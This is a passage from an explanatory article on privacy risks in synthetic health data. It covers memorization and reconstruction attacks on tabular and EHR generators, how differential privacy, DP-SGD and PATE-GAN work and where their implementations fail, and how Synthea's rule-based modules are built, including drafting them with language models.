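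The two other neural generators, CTGAN and TVAE, had no measurable gap, so it would be wrong to say that all neural generators memorize. CTGAN's result means little, because its table was almost useless for predicting anybody's income, but TVAE preserved part of the link between income and the other columns. Synthpop and TabDDPM captured that link about equally well, since the attacks did equally well on both tables for people outside the data. Only TabDDPM's table revealed much more about the people in the training data. On this dataset, at least, a developer could have used Synthpop to preserve the link without the memorization.

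These gaps come from one small census table and an unusually well-informed attacker. They are also averages, which Golob and colleagues note can hide a few people whose records were memorized. An older disclosure measure, which relies on exact matches between quasi-identifiers, would have misled an auditor here by rating rank swapping as safer than Synthpop and TVAE.

For health data, Golob and colleagues used a 22-column diabetes dataset from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), with mostly yes-or-no answers. They attacked tables made from 1,000 people and averaged the results over all the methods. A random forest that guessed whether a person had high blood pressure scored 68.1 for people in the data and about 62 for people outside it. For stroke, the scores were 56.0 and about 50, and 50 is no better than guessing. High blood pressure is fairly predictable from a person's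 other answers, but stroke is not, so what the attacker learned about strokes came almost entirely from the individuals' own records. The average includes cell suppression and rank swapping, so it doesn't measure the risk from a typical generator.

Enlarging the dataset lowered the risk with TabDDPM but raised it with cell suppression. When Golob and colleagues increased the diabetes dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 people, the random forest's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7, close to the 42.5 that always guessing the most common answer would have scored. The likely reason, described in the previous section, is that a diffusion model takes longer to store any one record when it has more records to fit. Against cell suppression, the score rose from 58.6 to 87.1, because in a larger dataset more people share their quasi-identifiers with enough others to escape deletion, and the method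 publishes their real records.

An attacker who already knows the few facts that predict the rest of a record gains little from knowing more. On the diabetes data, going from 4 known columns to 16 raised the random forest's score by only 1.6 points. On the census data, going from 3 known columns to 6 added 15.5 points, but going from 6 to 10 added only 2.7.

The risk was uneven between people. Golob and colleagues picked out the 10% of people in the census data with the most unusual quasi-identifiers. Against TabDDPM, the attacker's score for these people was 3.4 times as high as for everyone else. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up 1.1% of the data, it was seven times as high as for white people. Synthpop exposed unusual and ordinary people about equally. Cell suppression protected American Indians and Alaska Natives, but mostly by removing them from the data.

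Different attacks also exposed different people. Golob and colleagues ranked 10,000 of TabDDPM's training records by how exposed they were to a distance attack, and separately to a reconstruction attack. Of these records, 3,269 were in the more exposed half for only one of the two attacks. The records singled out by the distance attack belonged to fairly typical people who had some rare hidden value and a near-exact copy in the synthetic table. Those singled out by the reconstruction attack belonged to unusual people who had no such copy, so they would have looked safe if judged by distance to the closest record.

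### Prompting a model of hospital records

The tables in these experiments have at most 130 columns, but a hospital record can contain thousands of different codes spread over years. The most detailed privacy study of models of such records is *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025). It examines EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV that represents a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results. The paper introduces six tests, which assume an attacker who can enter prompts but cannot see the model's weights.

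| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | How closely does a continuation match the patient's real history? | Closer with longer prompts, but the best matches were routine laboratory codes |
| Sensitivity | Does the model produce a stigmatized diagnosis that the prompt leaves out? | Sometimes, with longer prompts |
| Probing | Can a classifier read such diagnoses from the model's internal summary of a patient? | Barely better than guessing |
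| Membership | Does the model find training patients' histories more probable than other patients'? | Slightly, but not significantly |
| Perturbation | Does the prediction survive a change of age? | In the main examples, yes, for similar ages |
| Sub-population | Are patients with rare codes, or very old patients, more exposed? | Two rare codes raised concern |

The sensitivity test is the closest to a real attack. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose three groups of diagnoses: infections (such as HIV and hepatitis), substance abuse, and mental illness. For each patient, they removed every code directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. In each cell below, the first number is the AUC, here the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above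 a random patient without it. The second is the number of flagged patients.

| Diagnosis | Age only | First 10 codes | First 20 codes | First 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 / 0 | 0.67 / 6 | 0.70 / 8 | 0.74 / 23 |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 / 0 | 0.71 / 49 | 0.72 / 41 | 0.75 / 162 |
| Mental illness | 0.60 / 0 | 0.67 / 8 | 0.68 / 11 | 0.72 / 202 |

An attacker who knew only a patient's age learned almost nothing. When the attacker knew the first 50 codes in a patient's record, 72% of the patients flagged for mental illness had such a diagnosis, compared with about 6% of all patients. But the attack flagged few patients, and it identified only 11% of those with mental illness, 8% of those with substance abuse and 2% of those with an infectious disease. An attacker who has 50 codes from someone's hospital record also already knows a good deal about that person without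 the model.

These numbers do not measure how much the model memorized, because a doctor who read the same 50 codes would also guess some diagnoses correctly. Tonekaboni and colleagues report no sensitivity results for patients outside the training data, so readers cannot calculate a memorization gap. Instead, they looked at individual cases. One flagged prompt contained a very low count of CD8 immune cells, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of continuations. They considered this a reasonable medical inference, because such counts are common in people with HIV.

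Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and discharged soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw nothing in the prompt to justify this, so they counted the case as a failure and marked it for further testing. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because heavy drinking is a well-known cause of falls in middle age and a doctor might also have suspected alcohol abuse. The 31% rate is also only just above the threshold.

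The perturbation test is meant to settle such cases. The tester changes only a personal detail in the prompt, such as the patient's age, and generates new continuations. If the model has learned a medical pattern, a patient a few years older should get nearly the same prediction. If it is reproducing one person's record, the prediction should largely disappear once the prompt no longer fits that person. Tonekaboni and colleagues tried this on a toy model they had set up to produce a rare code, 9, whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. Every continuation of that opening contained a 9, but only about 2.5% did when they changed the first digit.

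In the two main examples from EHRMamba2, correct predictions of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse stayed stable for patients of similar age, which suggests medical inference. The predicted probability of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, but a real medical pattern can also depend on age.

The test can mistake medical knowledge for memorization, because the likelihood of some diagnoses changes sharply with age. It can also miss memorization, because a model could retrieve the stored record despite the wrong age if the other codes in the prompt are distinctive enough. Age was the only demographic detail that EHRMamba2 used, so the testers had little else to vary. Running the same prompts on a second model, trained without the patient in question, would give a clearer answer but require training another model.

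For the sub-population test, Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two prompts led to worrying predictions. The rare codes in those prompts, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, were already the kind of condition the test was meant to detect, so an attacker would have learned little from the model's answer. For patients over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC-IV and are easier to identify, the sensitivity test flagged nobody at any prompt length.

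EHRMamba2 therefore shows no clear sign of memorization. But models of this general kind can memorize, since the overtrained model in the first section reproduced its 1,000 training patients' histories when prompted. Memorization evidently depends heavily on how a developer trains the model and on the number of patients in the training data.

### When attacks fail

Zhumagambetov and colleagues varied the number of patients in the training data, using sets of 25 to 21,057 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. They trained four generators: a GAN called GHOSTS, a transformer called HALO, a variational autoencoder called KoVAE and a diffusion model called Diffusion-TS. Each synthetic record covered 48 hours, with nine measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure at ten-minute intervals. The attacks used distance, local density, or a classifier trained to tell synthetic records from reference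 patients.

Several attacks worked when the training set was very small. At around 100 stays, some no longer worked but others still did. Diffusion-TS was the most vulnerable, and when trained on fewer than 250 stays, it produced output markedly closer to its training patients than to other patients. Above 500 stays, no attack on any of the four generators did better than guessing. The same was true when Zhumagambetov and colleagues attacked fixed details such as age, sex and marital status, which only GHOSTS and HALO could generate.

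A failed attack can mean that the generator is safe or that the attack is poor. To find out which, Zhumagambetov and colleagues gave the attacks the real training data instead of the synthetic data. This is the worst possible leak, so a working attack should score close to 1.

| Attack | AUC with 1,000 real stays | AUC with 21,057 real stays |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest record | 0.97 | 1.00 |
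| Number of records within a radius | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Density ratio, simple estimate | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Distance, corrected by a reference sample | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Density ratio, estimated by a neural network | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Classifier of synthetic and reference records | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two attacks could not recognize the training patients even when given their records, so their failure against the generators is not evidence of safety. The corrected distance attack did almost as badly on the large dataset. The simple distance attacks, however, recognized almost all the patients in this check, and they succeeded against the same generators when those were trained on few patients. If the generators had still copied patients wholesale when trained on more than 500 stays, these attacks would very probably have detected it.

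The experiment doesn't fully support Zhumagambetov and colleagues' conclusion that such data can be regarded as anonymous under conditions that a developer can verify. AUC is an average over all patients, so it can hide the exposure of a few. Suppose an attack identified 1% of the training patients with certainty and guessed about the rest. Its AUC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. In the largest training set, which contained 16,320 patients, this attack would expose about 163 people.

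The figure of 500 does not apply to other generators either, and Zhumagambetov and colleagues warn against treating their results as universal. On two census datasets of 10,000 people each, Golob and colleagues found that distance attacks on TabDDPM still had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.80. Dar and colleagues found copies of about a third of the training images in a diffusion model trained on 10,000 chest X-rays. These experiments used different data, generators and training lengths, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. A hospital would have to test its own generator on its own data.

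Zhumagambetov and colleagues also left out attacks on hidden values. They argued that these attacks require the target to be in the training data, so a generator that resists membership inference is safe from them too. This argument would hold if the generator resisted every possible membership attack, but they showed only that it resisted the ones they tried. In Golob and colleagues' experiment, a distance attack missed many of the people whom a reconstruction attack exposed. Neither team tested an attacker who has the model's weights. This hardly matters for a hospital that publishes only a synthetic file, but one that shares the model itself cannot rely on their results.

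## Differential privacy during training

Differential privacy limits what the training procedure can reveal about any one person, even to attacks that have not yet been invented. Testing a generator with known attacks cannot provide this protection, because a better attack may still succeed on the same file. Zhumagambetov and colleagues, whose attacks failed against generators trained on more than 500 intensive-care stays, expect their safety margin to shrink as attacks improve. A hospital cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded, so it may be too late to protect patients when a better attack appears.

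### The definition

Suppose the invented HIV clinic runs its training program twice, once on all its records and once without Anna's. Training uses random numbers, so each run could produce many different generators, some more probable than others. Differential privacy requires that Anna's record change these probabilities only slightly:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training program, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible outputs. If δ is zero, the program has ε-differential privacy, and adding or removing a record can't make any output more than e^ε times as probable. ε is called the privacy budget. If δ is above zero, the program has (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which allows a small probability of outputs that break this limit. δ has to be tiny, because a program that published each record unchanged with a probability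 of 1 in 1,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001, and in a clinic with 5,000 patients it would expose five of them on average. Researchers often set δ to 0.00001.

The simplest example is a survey technique called randomized response. A patient answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Each answer is then three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

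The inequality has to hold for every possible record, so Anna gets the same guarantee as Boris. If the training program satisfies the inequality, so does anything anyone later computes from the trained generator, including the synthetic file. A hospital can therefore publish the model's weights under the same guarantee.

### What ε means for a guess

Suppose an attacker thinks Anna's record is as likely to be in the training data as not. Any output of the program is at most e^ε times as probable with her record as without it, so seeing the output can raise the odds that her record was included from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1. The attacker's guess is therefore right with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). A tiny δ barely changes this limit.

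| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Best possible accuracy of a 50/50 guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The limit depends on what the attacker believed beforehand, but it holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. A neighbour who initially thought there was a 1% chance that Anna was a patient could raise that estimate to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, or 99.6% if ε is 10.

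There is no agreed value for ε. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, suggested values from 0.01 to about 1.1. According to *CoRTeC* (2026), a paper on synthetic tables, recent work usually highlights results at 1 or below. Developers of neural networks often accept any value under 10, and the 2020 US Census used a higher one. In the table, an ε of 10 appears to give no protection, although the real risk can be much lower.

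### Training with noise

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of records, calculates how to change the weights so that the network fits the batch better, and makes that change. DP-SGD limits how much any single record can influence the weights.

The program first draws a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that measure how the model's error on that record changes as each weight changes. The program then clips the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit C. Next, it sums them and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times C to every number in the sum. Finally, it divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights.

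Here is an example with two weights and C = 1. Boris is a typical patient, and his gradient is (0.3, 0.4). Its length is 0.5, so clipping doesn't change it. The network fits Anna's record poorly, and her gradient is (6, 8), with a length of 10. Clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 1, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1, so an observer can't tell with any confidence whether Anna's gradient is in the sum. But if 1,000 patients like Boris have gradients that point in about the same direction, the sum has a length of about 500. The noise is small by comparison, so the network can still learn what many patients have in common.

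Each step reveals a little, so the program also has to track the total. The crudest method is to add up the budgets of all the steps, so 5,000 steps at 0.01 each would give an ε of 50. Better methods give a much smaller total because they take into account that the noise is independent at each step and that an attacker doesn't know which batches contained Anna. When the budget runs out, training has to stop. A developer who wants to train for longer must add more noise or accept a larger ε.

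In a GAN, only the discriminator receives real records, so the developer needs to add noise only to the discriminator's gradients. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation Using Context-Aware GANs* (Kotal and Joshi, 2025) points out that the generator then has the same differential privacy guarantee as the discriminator, because it learns only from the discriminator.

### Training with teachers

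PATE-GAN protects real records by dividing them into separate groups and training one discriminator, called a teacher, on each group (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024, *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*). The generator produces artificial patients, and every teacher votes on whether each one looks real or fake. The program adds noise to the vote counts and uses the result to train another discriminator, the student, which never receives a real record. The generator then learns to produce patients that the student classifies as real.

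Anna's record is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote on each artificial patient. If 14 of 20 teachers vote "real", the count without her would be between 13 and 15, and noise of a few votes hides the difference. Each noisy count uses up some of the privacy budget.

The original PATE-GAN paper used one teacher for every 1,000 records. At that ratio, a registry of 20,000 patients would have 20 teachers, but a clinic with 1,000 patients would have only one. With a single teacher, noise strong enough to hide one vote would hide the entire result. The clinic could train more teachers on fewer patients each, but they would be worse at recognizing a realistic record.

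### One patient, several records

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but patients often have several, so removing one record does not always remove the patient. Dar and colleagues' chest X-ray dataset, for example, contained about four images per patient.

If a program guarantees an ε of 1 for each X-ray, a patient with four X-rays has an ε of up to 4, and δ grows as well. The limit on the accuracy of a membership guess then rises from 73.1% to as much as 98.2%. Patients with the most records get the weakest guarantee, and they are often the sickest.

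The solution is to make the patient the unit of protection. In DP-SGD, the program can combine the gradients of all of a patient's records before clipping, or use only a limited number of records from each patient. In PATE-GAN, all of a patient's records have to go to the same teacher. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, note that person-level protection is often infeasible for language models trained on web pages, because information about one person is scattered over many documents. Hospital records are easier to group by person because they usually carry a patient number. But a reader who sees only "ε = 1" in a report can't tell whether the guarantee covers a patient, a stay or a single scan.

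### How much protection each budget buys

Golob and colleagues, who compared reconstruction attacks on published tables, also varied ε from 0.1 to 1,000 for six differentially private generators, none of which is a neural network. Most count how often combinations of values occur, add noise to the counts, and produce records that fit the noisy counts.

On the census data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 improved the attacker's average score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, and for three of the six generators the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For example, a random forest attacking the MST generator scored 16.0 at ε = 0.1, 22.1 at 1, 24.1 at 10 and 25.4 at 1,000. Always guessing the most common value scored about 10.

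The curve flattens because these generators can represent only fairly simple patterns. By default, MST uses counts for pairs of columns. Once those counts are nearly exact, reducing the noise further doesn't help an attacker who needs to know how values combine across many columns. The memorization gap was also indistinguishable from zero for all six generators, even at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is practically worthless. Much of the protection at high privacy budgets therefore came from the simplicity of the generators rather than the noise.

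Membership inference is different because the attacker only needs to learn whether Anna's record was in the training data. Earlier work that Golob and colleagues cite found that attacks on MST and another of the six, PrivateGSD, kept improving up to ε = 1,000. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) gives one reason. At budgets of 100 and 1,000, MST chose the same 14 pairs of columns in at least 42 of 50 runs. An attacker can therefore run MST on similar data to learn which pairs it probably used, then check whether Anna's values for those pairs are slightly more common than expected in the synthetic file. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) used this principle to build a faster and more accurate attack, described in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, and won a competition with it.

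General-purpose distance attacks detected almost none of this leakage, with an AUC of about 0.5 at every privacy budget against the same kinds of generator. A data holder who had tried only those attacks would have concluded that ε = 1,000 was as safe as ε = 1.

The sweep does not support using ε = 10 for a neural generator, because Golob and colleagues did not test any generator trained with DP-SGD. A diffusion model has enough capacity to store individual records, so its curve may well continue to rise where MST's levels off.

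### From ε to the risks that regulators ask about

The European Medicines Agency and the ISO standards body describe privacy in terms of the risks of re-identification and inference, not ε. Kulynych and colleagues worked out how to convert ε into these risks, and found that the usual conversions greatly exaggerate them.

Suppose the clinic publishes one total with Gaussian noise, and the noise has a standard deviation equal to the most that one patient can change the total. With δ at 0.00001, ε is about 4.4, and the formula for a 50/50 guess gives a limit of 98.8% on the attacker's accuracy. The attacker has to decide which of two heavily overlapping bell curves the published number came from. The best rule is to choose the curve with the nearer centre, and it is right only 69.1% of the time. The limit is so much higher because ε has to cover extreme values that would make the right curve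 almost certain, and these hardly ever occur.

Kulynych and colleagues therefore use the whole trade-off between an attacker's false positives and false negatives. If an attack wrongly labels a share α of non-members as members of the training data, f(α) is the smallest share of members it can miss. The researchers prove that the same function also limits the success of attacks that single out a person's record, infer a hidden value or reconstruct a record.

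success with the release ≤ 1 − f(success without the release)

If an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing a hidden value without the noisy total, releasing the total raises that chance to at most 9.2%. For any starting chance, the increase is at most 38 percentage points.

The difference is also large for real releases. For the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, which has an ε of 10.6, the standard analysis puts the limit on an attacker's gain at more than 99 points. An improved older method puts it at 73, and Kulynych and colleagues' method puts it at 52. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview with two of the researchers by SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, mentions a case in which the limit fell from 99% to 26%. Developers can also use the newer method to add less noise at the same level of risk. In a test on classifying the sentiment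 of sentences, about 20% less noise raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

Kulynych and colleagues calculate that the census release would improve an attacker's guesses about a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 by less than 0.001 percentage points. This is less reassuring than it seems, because their starting point is the best guess without the release. Guessing that nobody has the disease is already right 99.99% of the time, so even publishing everybody's diagnosis could add only 0.01 percentage points. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the figure about the risk to people who have the disease. They warn that a badly chosen starting point can make a release look safer than it is, and for public releases they recommend the limit that holds for every starting point.

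### What it costs

In *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026) measured how much differential privacy reduces the usefulness of synthetic cancer data. They used two datasets on the activity of 978 genes in tumour samples, one from about 1,000 breast cancer patients and the other from about 5,000 patients with various cancers. They trained one classifier on synthetic data and another on real data to recognize the subtype or type of cancer, then tested both on real patients. The table gives the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, for the classifier trained on synthetic data as a percentage of the score for the one trained on real data.

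| Generator | ε | Breast cancer | Various cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate normal distribution | none | 100.1 | 99.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | none | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| Variational autoencoder with noisy gradients | 4 | 47.4 | 77.7 |
| Model fitted to noisy counts (DP-PGM) | 4 | 85.2 | 90.8 |
| GAN (CTGAN) | none | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| GAN (CTGAN) with differential privacy | 50 | 31.0 | 8.3 |

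With noise added during training, the variational autoencoder lost about half its usefulness on the smaller dataset and a fifth on the larger one, but it also gained the most privacy of the generators compared. It had been the most exposed of them, with an attack AUC of up to 0.91, and the noise reduced the attacks to little better than guessing.

DP-PGM kept far more of its usefulness at the same ε, so the choice of method matters as much as the privacy budget. But synthetic data that scores well on one task can still be damaged in other ways. On the breast cancer data, a classifier trained on DP-PGM's output shared only 4% of its most important genes with one trained on real data, compared with 27% for the ordinary variational autoencoder. No pair of genes in DP-PGM's data was strongly correlated, although many are in real patients, so a researcher looking for genes that act together would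 find only weaker links.

The GAN's results were poor with or without differential privacy, so its low scores are weak evidence of how much the added noise reduces quality. But the synthetic patients from the version trained with noise barely varied. The activity of groups of related genes differed less than 3% as much between them as between real patients.

Training can also become erratic. Ganev and colleagues ran six public versions of PATE-GAN on brain-activity recordings used to detect epileptic seizures. A classifier trained on real data had an AUC of 0.81. At ε = 1, classifiers trained on synthetic data from the two versions closest to the published method reached 0.67 and 0.70. With a larger privacy budget, which should have improved these scores, both fell to about 0.6, and two other versions dropped almost to 0.5.

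Clipping and noise most impair what a generator learns about small groups. Unusual patients' gradients tend to be the longest, so clipping shortens them the most, and the combined gradient of a few patients may not stand out from the noise. The clearest evidence is from credit card data in which only 0.17% of records belonged to the class of interest, a proportion typical of a rare disease. At ε = 1, classifiers trained on the output of four of the six PATE-GAN versions recognized this class about as well as guessing. Classifiers trained on the output of the other two had AUCs of 0.63 and 0.74.

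The same noise protects small groups from attackers. When Golob and colleagues attacked MST at ε = 1, people with unusual quasi-identifiers were no more exposed than anyone else, whereas a diffusion model had exposed them 3.4 times as much. However, the noise also means that the synthetic data contain less information about these people.

### When the program does not keep the promise

The guarantee applies to the algorithm as specified, but the program that implements it may contain mistakes. To check a program, an auditor runs it many times with a chosen record and many times without it, and tries to tell the outputs apart. If the auditor reports the record as present in 80% of the runs with it and 5% of the runs without it, ε must be at least ln(0.80 / 0.05), or about 2.8, so a program that was supposed to have an ε of 1 fails the audit. Real audits also allow for chance variation in these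 percentages.

*What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) audited six programs that produce synthetic tables. Four violated differential privacy because they read basic facts, such as the range of each column, directly from the data. If a clinic's oldest patient is 103 and the program copies the age range without noise, the synthetic file can reveal that somebody of that age was a patient there. The audit also found a new error in a GAN that had been successfully submitted to a US government competition.

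In their audit of MST, the measured leakage depended heavily on the attack. MST guaranteed an ε of at most 4. Attacks that used only the synthetic data measured an ε of 0.00, which would suggest perfect privacy. An attack that had access to the model and used a dataset designed to expose the leak measured 3.10, which is within the guarantee but close to its limit.

The six PATE-GAN programs did worse. All leaked more than their stated ε of 1 allows, even when Ganev and colleagues attacked only the synthetic data and used a real cervical cancer dataset. The researchers found 19 privacy violations. Two programs had no teachers, and in another every teacher eventually received all the data. One used the wrong Python symbol for "to the power of", so it added too little noise. Even the two programs that divided the data correctly leaked too much, and the researchers suspect a problem in PATE-GAN's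 privacy analysis. They reported the errors in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them. Two of the programs belong to software libraries with more than 4,500 downloads a month each.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) attributes most violations in differential privacy software to four causes: private data reaching code that should not depend on it, miscalculating how much one person's data can change a result, adding the wrong amount of noise, and faulty basic routines. Even correct programs with the same ε can leak very different amounts in practice if they use different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data. A hospital that uses differential privacy therefore still needs to test its generator for leakage.

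### Is the guarantee worth having?

Zhumagambetov and colleagues argue that differential privacy would have made their generators worse. Their attacks on the generators had already failed, so in their view adding noise could not have measurably improved privacy and would have made the data less useful and the training harder to control. They add that developers who want useful data choose such a large ε that little of the guarantee remains. They cite a financial dataset with a promised ε of 8 in which researchers found real names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

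This argument is partly convincing. Öztürk and colleagues' results confirm that differential privacy can cause a large loss of utility, and the audits confirm that the claimed privacy guarantees often do not hold. But Zhumagambetov and colleagues did not train any generator with differential privacy, so they did not measure how much utility they would have lost. Their data came from 16,320 patients, and the loss tends to shrink as datasets grow.

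They also state that attacks on hidden values fall outside the usual scope of differential privacy. Kulynych and colleagues' proof contradicts this. Differential privacy limits how much a patient's own record can improve an attack, although the attacker can still use general medical patterns.

The main objection is that their tests could not detect some leakage, for example if a low average hid a few exposed patients. Öztürk and colleagues warn of this in their own results. In the audit of MST, a stronger attack revealed plenty of leakage where other attacks had revealed none. Differential privacy protects unusual patients, even against an attacker who has the model's weights, as long as the program is correct, the guarantee is defined per patient and ε is small enough to give meaningful protection.

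Zhumagambetov and colleagues' position is defensible for a hospital that publishes one synthetic file from tens of thousands of patients, if it accepts an unknown risk to a few people. It is much harder to defend for a hospital that shares the model itself. Small datasets are the most difficult case. Generators trained on a few hundred patients leak the most, so those patients most need a guarantee, but the noise also damages the data most when there are so few records.

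## How rule-based generators produce patients

A rule-based generator creates patients by applying written rules with random numbers. It has no training run during which a developer would add noise. Synthea, one such generator, comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In *Synthea* (2018), Walonoski, Kramer and colleagues presented a version that covered the ten most frequent reasons for seeing a primary care doctor and ten major chronic conditions. Synthea has since grown to more than 80 modules, which Brown University used for a 2026 dataset of synthetic Rhode Island residents.

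### A simulated life

Synthea uses US Census figures to generate people whose sex, race, age and other characteristics fit a given region. It then simulates each person separately from birth until death or the present day, according to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, so one synthetic patient cannot infect another.

Modules define the diseases and treatments. Each module is a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Every synthetic patient enters all the modules at birth and moves through them in parallel. Clinical states add something to the health record, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or an operation. Control states only regulate the timing. A Delay state holds the patient for a period that is either fixed or drawn from a uniform, Gaussian or exponential distribution. A Guard state holds the patient until some condition is true, for example until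 a man turns 40.

A transition connects each state to the next. Direct transitions always lead to the same state. Distributed transitions lead to one of several states at random, with given probabilities. Conditional transitions lead to different states depending on a test, such as whether the patient smokes. Complex transitions combine conditions with probabilities, so smokers and non-smokers can have different chances of reaching each state.

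The simulation advances in steps of seven days by default. If a delay ends partway through a week, the program goes back and dates the next events from the correct day, according to Synthea's *Generic Module Framework*, the manual for writing modules. The manual also distinguishes the onset of a disease from its diagnosis, and only the date of diagnosis goes into the record. For example, a patient can develop a disease at 50 and be diagnosed at a check-up one to three years later, or die undiagnosed.

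Modules can affect each other through shared attributes, such as a flag that the patient has diabetes. *PySynthea* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes this design and a new Python version of the program that runs the original modules unchanged.

At the end of each simulated life, Synthea exports the record as plain tables and in formats that hospital software can read, including FHIR, the main standard for exchanging health records. The patients have addresses, social security numbers and names that contain digits, such as Mitchell808 Stoltenberg489, the example in MITRE's overview.

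### A module with four states

Here is a small module for gallstones, with invented numbers. The program draws each wait uniformly from the range given.

| State | Entry in the record | Wait | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 40 to 80 years, if gallstones come next | Gallstones 10%, End 90% |
| Gallstones | diagnosis | 2 to 10 weeks | Diagnosed before 70: Surgery 70%, End 30%. Diagnosed at 70 or later: Surgery 40%, End 60% |
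| Surgery | operation | none | End |
| End | none | | |

The program draws four random numbers between 0 and 1 to generate a synthetic patient named Clara. The first is 0.04, which is below 0.10, so she will develop gallstones. The second, 0.55, sets her wait at 40 + 0.55 × 40 = 62 years, and the program records the diagnosis at age 62. The third, 0.25, gives a wait of 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4 weeks. The fourth, 0.61, leads to surgery because Clara was diagnosed before 70 and 0.61 is below 0.70. If she had been diagnosed at 72, the same number would have led to End without an operation.

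Clara's record now has two entries, gallstones at 62 and an operation four weeks later. If another module had simulated her death at 58, the record would have neither.

In a population of 100,000 people who all live past 80, about 10,000 develop gallstones. Three quarters of the diagnoses come before 70, so the share of these patients who have surgery is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% = 62.5%. This share follows from the eight independent numbers in the table (four limits on the waits, one age limit and three probabilities) and is not itself written into the module.

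A real module would be longer, because it would put each wait in its own Delay state and place the diagnosis and the operation within doctor or hospital visits. Synthea reports an error if an operation happens outside a visit. The rules for allergic rhinitis (hay fever) already take up 300 lines, according to Appenzeller and colleagues.

### Where the rules come from

The numbers in a module can have four different origins, and one module may mix them.

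| Origin | Example | Does the developer need confidential records? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines and published statistics | Most of Synthea's standard rules | No |
| Expert judgement | A doctor's estimate where the literature has no figure | No |
| A language model's draft | A trial module for an overactive thyroid | No, unless the developer gives the model patient records |
| Statistics computed from a patient dataset | A brain tumour module based on German cancer registry reports | Yes |

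MITRE states that no real person's data goes into a Synthea module. Modules contain no individual records, but they do use published figures such as prevalence, which an agency or research team calculated from real patients' records. For example, according to Appenzeller and colleagues, the developers of Synthea's COVID-19 module took the symptoms, complications and outcomes from three studies and then generated 124,000 patients. If a published figure reveals something about a real patient, it did so when it was published, and a module that repeats it reveals nothing further.

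The literature seldom supplies every number that a module needs, so clinicians fill the gaps, and the source of a number is then hard to trace. *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development* (Kramer, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most cases nobody systematically recorded the clinical knowledge behind the existing modules. A doctor who has treated two patients with a rare complication could write a rule from memory that describes those two. This is probably uncommon, but a reader of the module could not tell whether a number came from those patients or from a journal.

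Kramer and colleagues at MITRE also tested whether language models can write modules. They gave three models available in mid-2024 a one-line prompt for a module on hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid. Two models got the order of onset, testing, diagnosis and treatment right, but all three used wrong codes for drugs and diagnoses. GPT-4o's module had no wait after the initial state, so the whole population fell ill at birth.

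A longer procedure worked better. The language model first wrote a disease profile, a numbered list of facts about the disease with their sources. It then drafted a module, citing the facts that justified each state. Software checked the module's structure, for example whether the probabilities added up to 100%. A second review compared the module with the profile, and the model used both checks to correct its draft. Experts still had to correct the profiles, mainly the numbers. Kramer and colleagues did not build a final check on whether the right share of the simulated population gets the disease.

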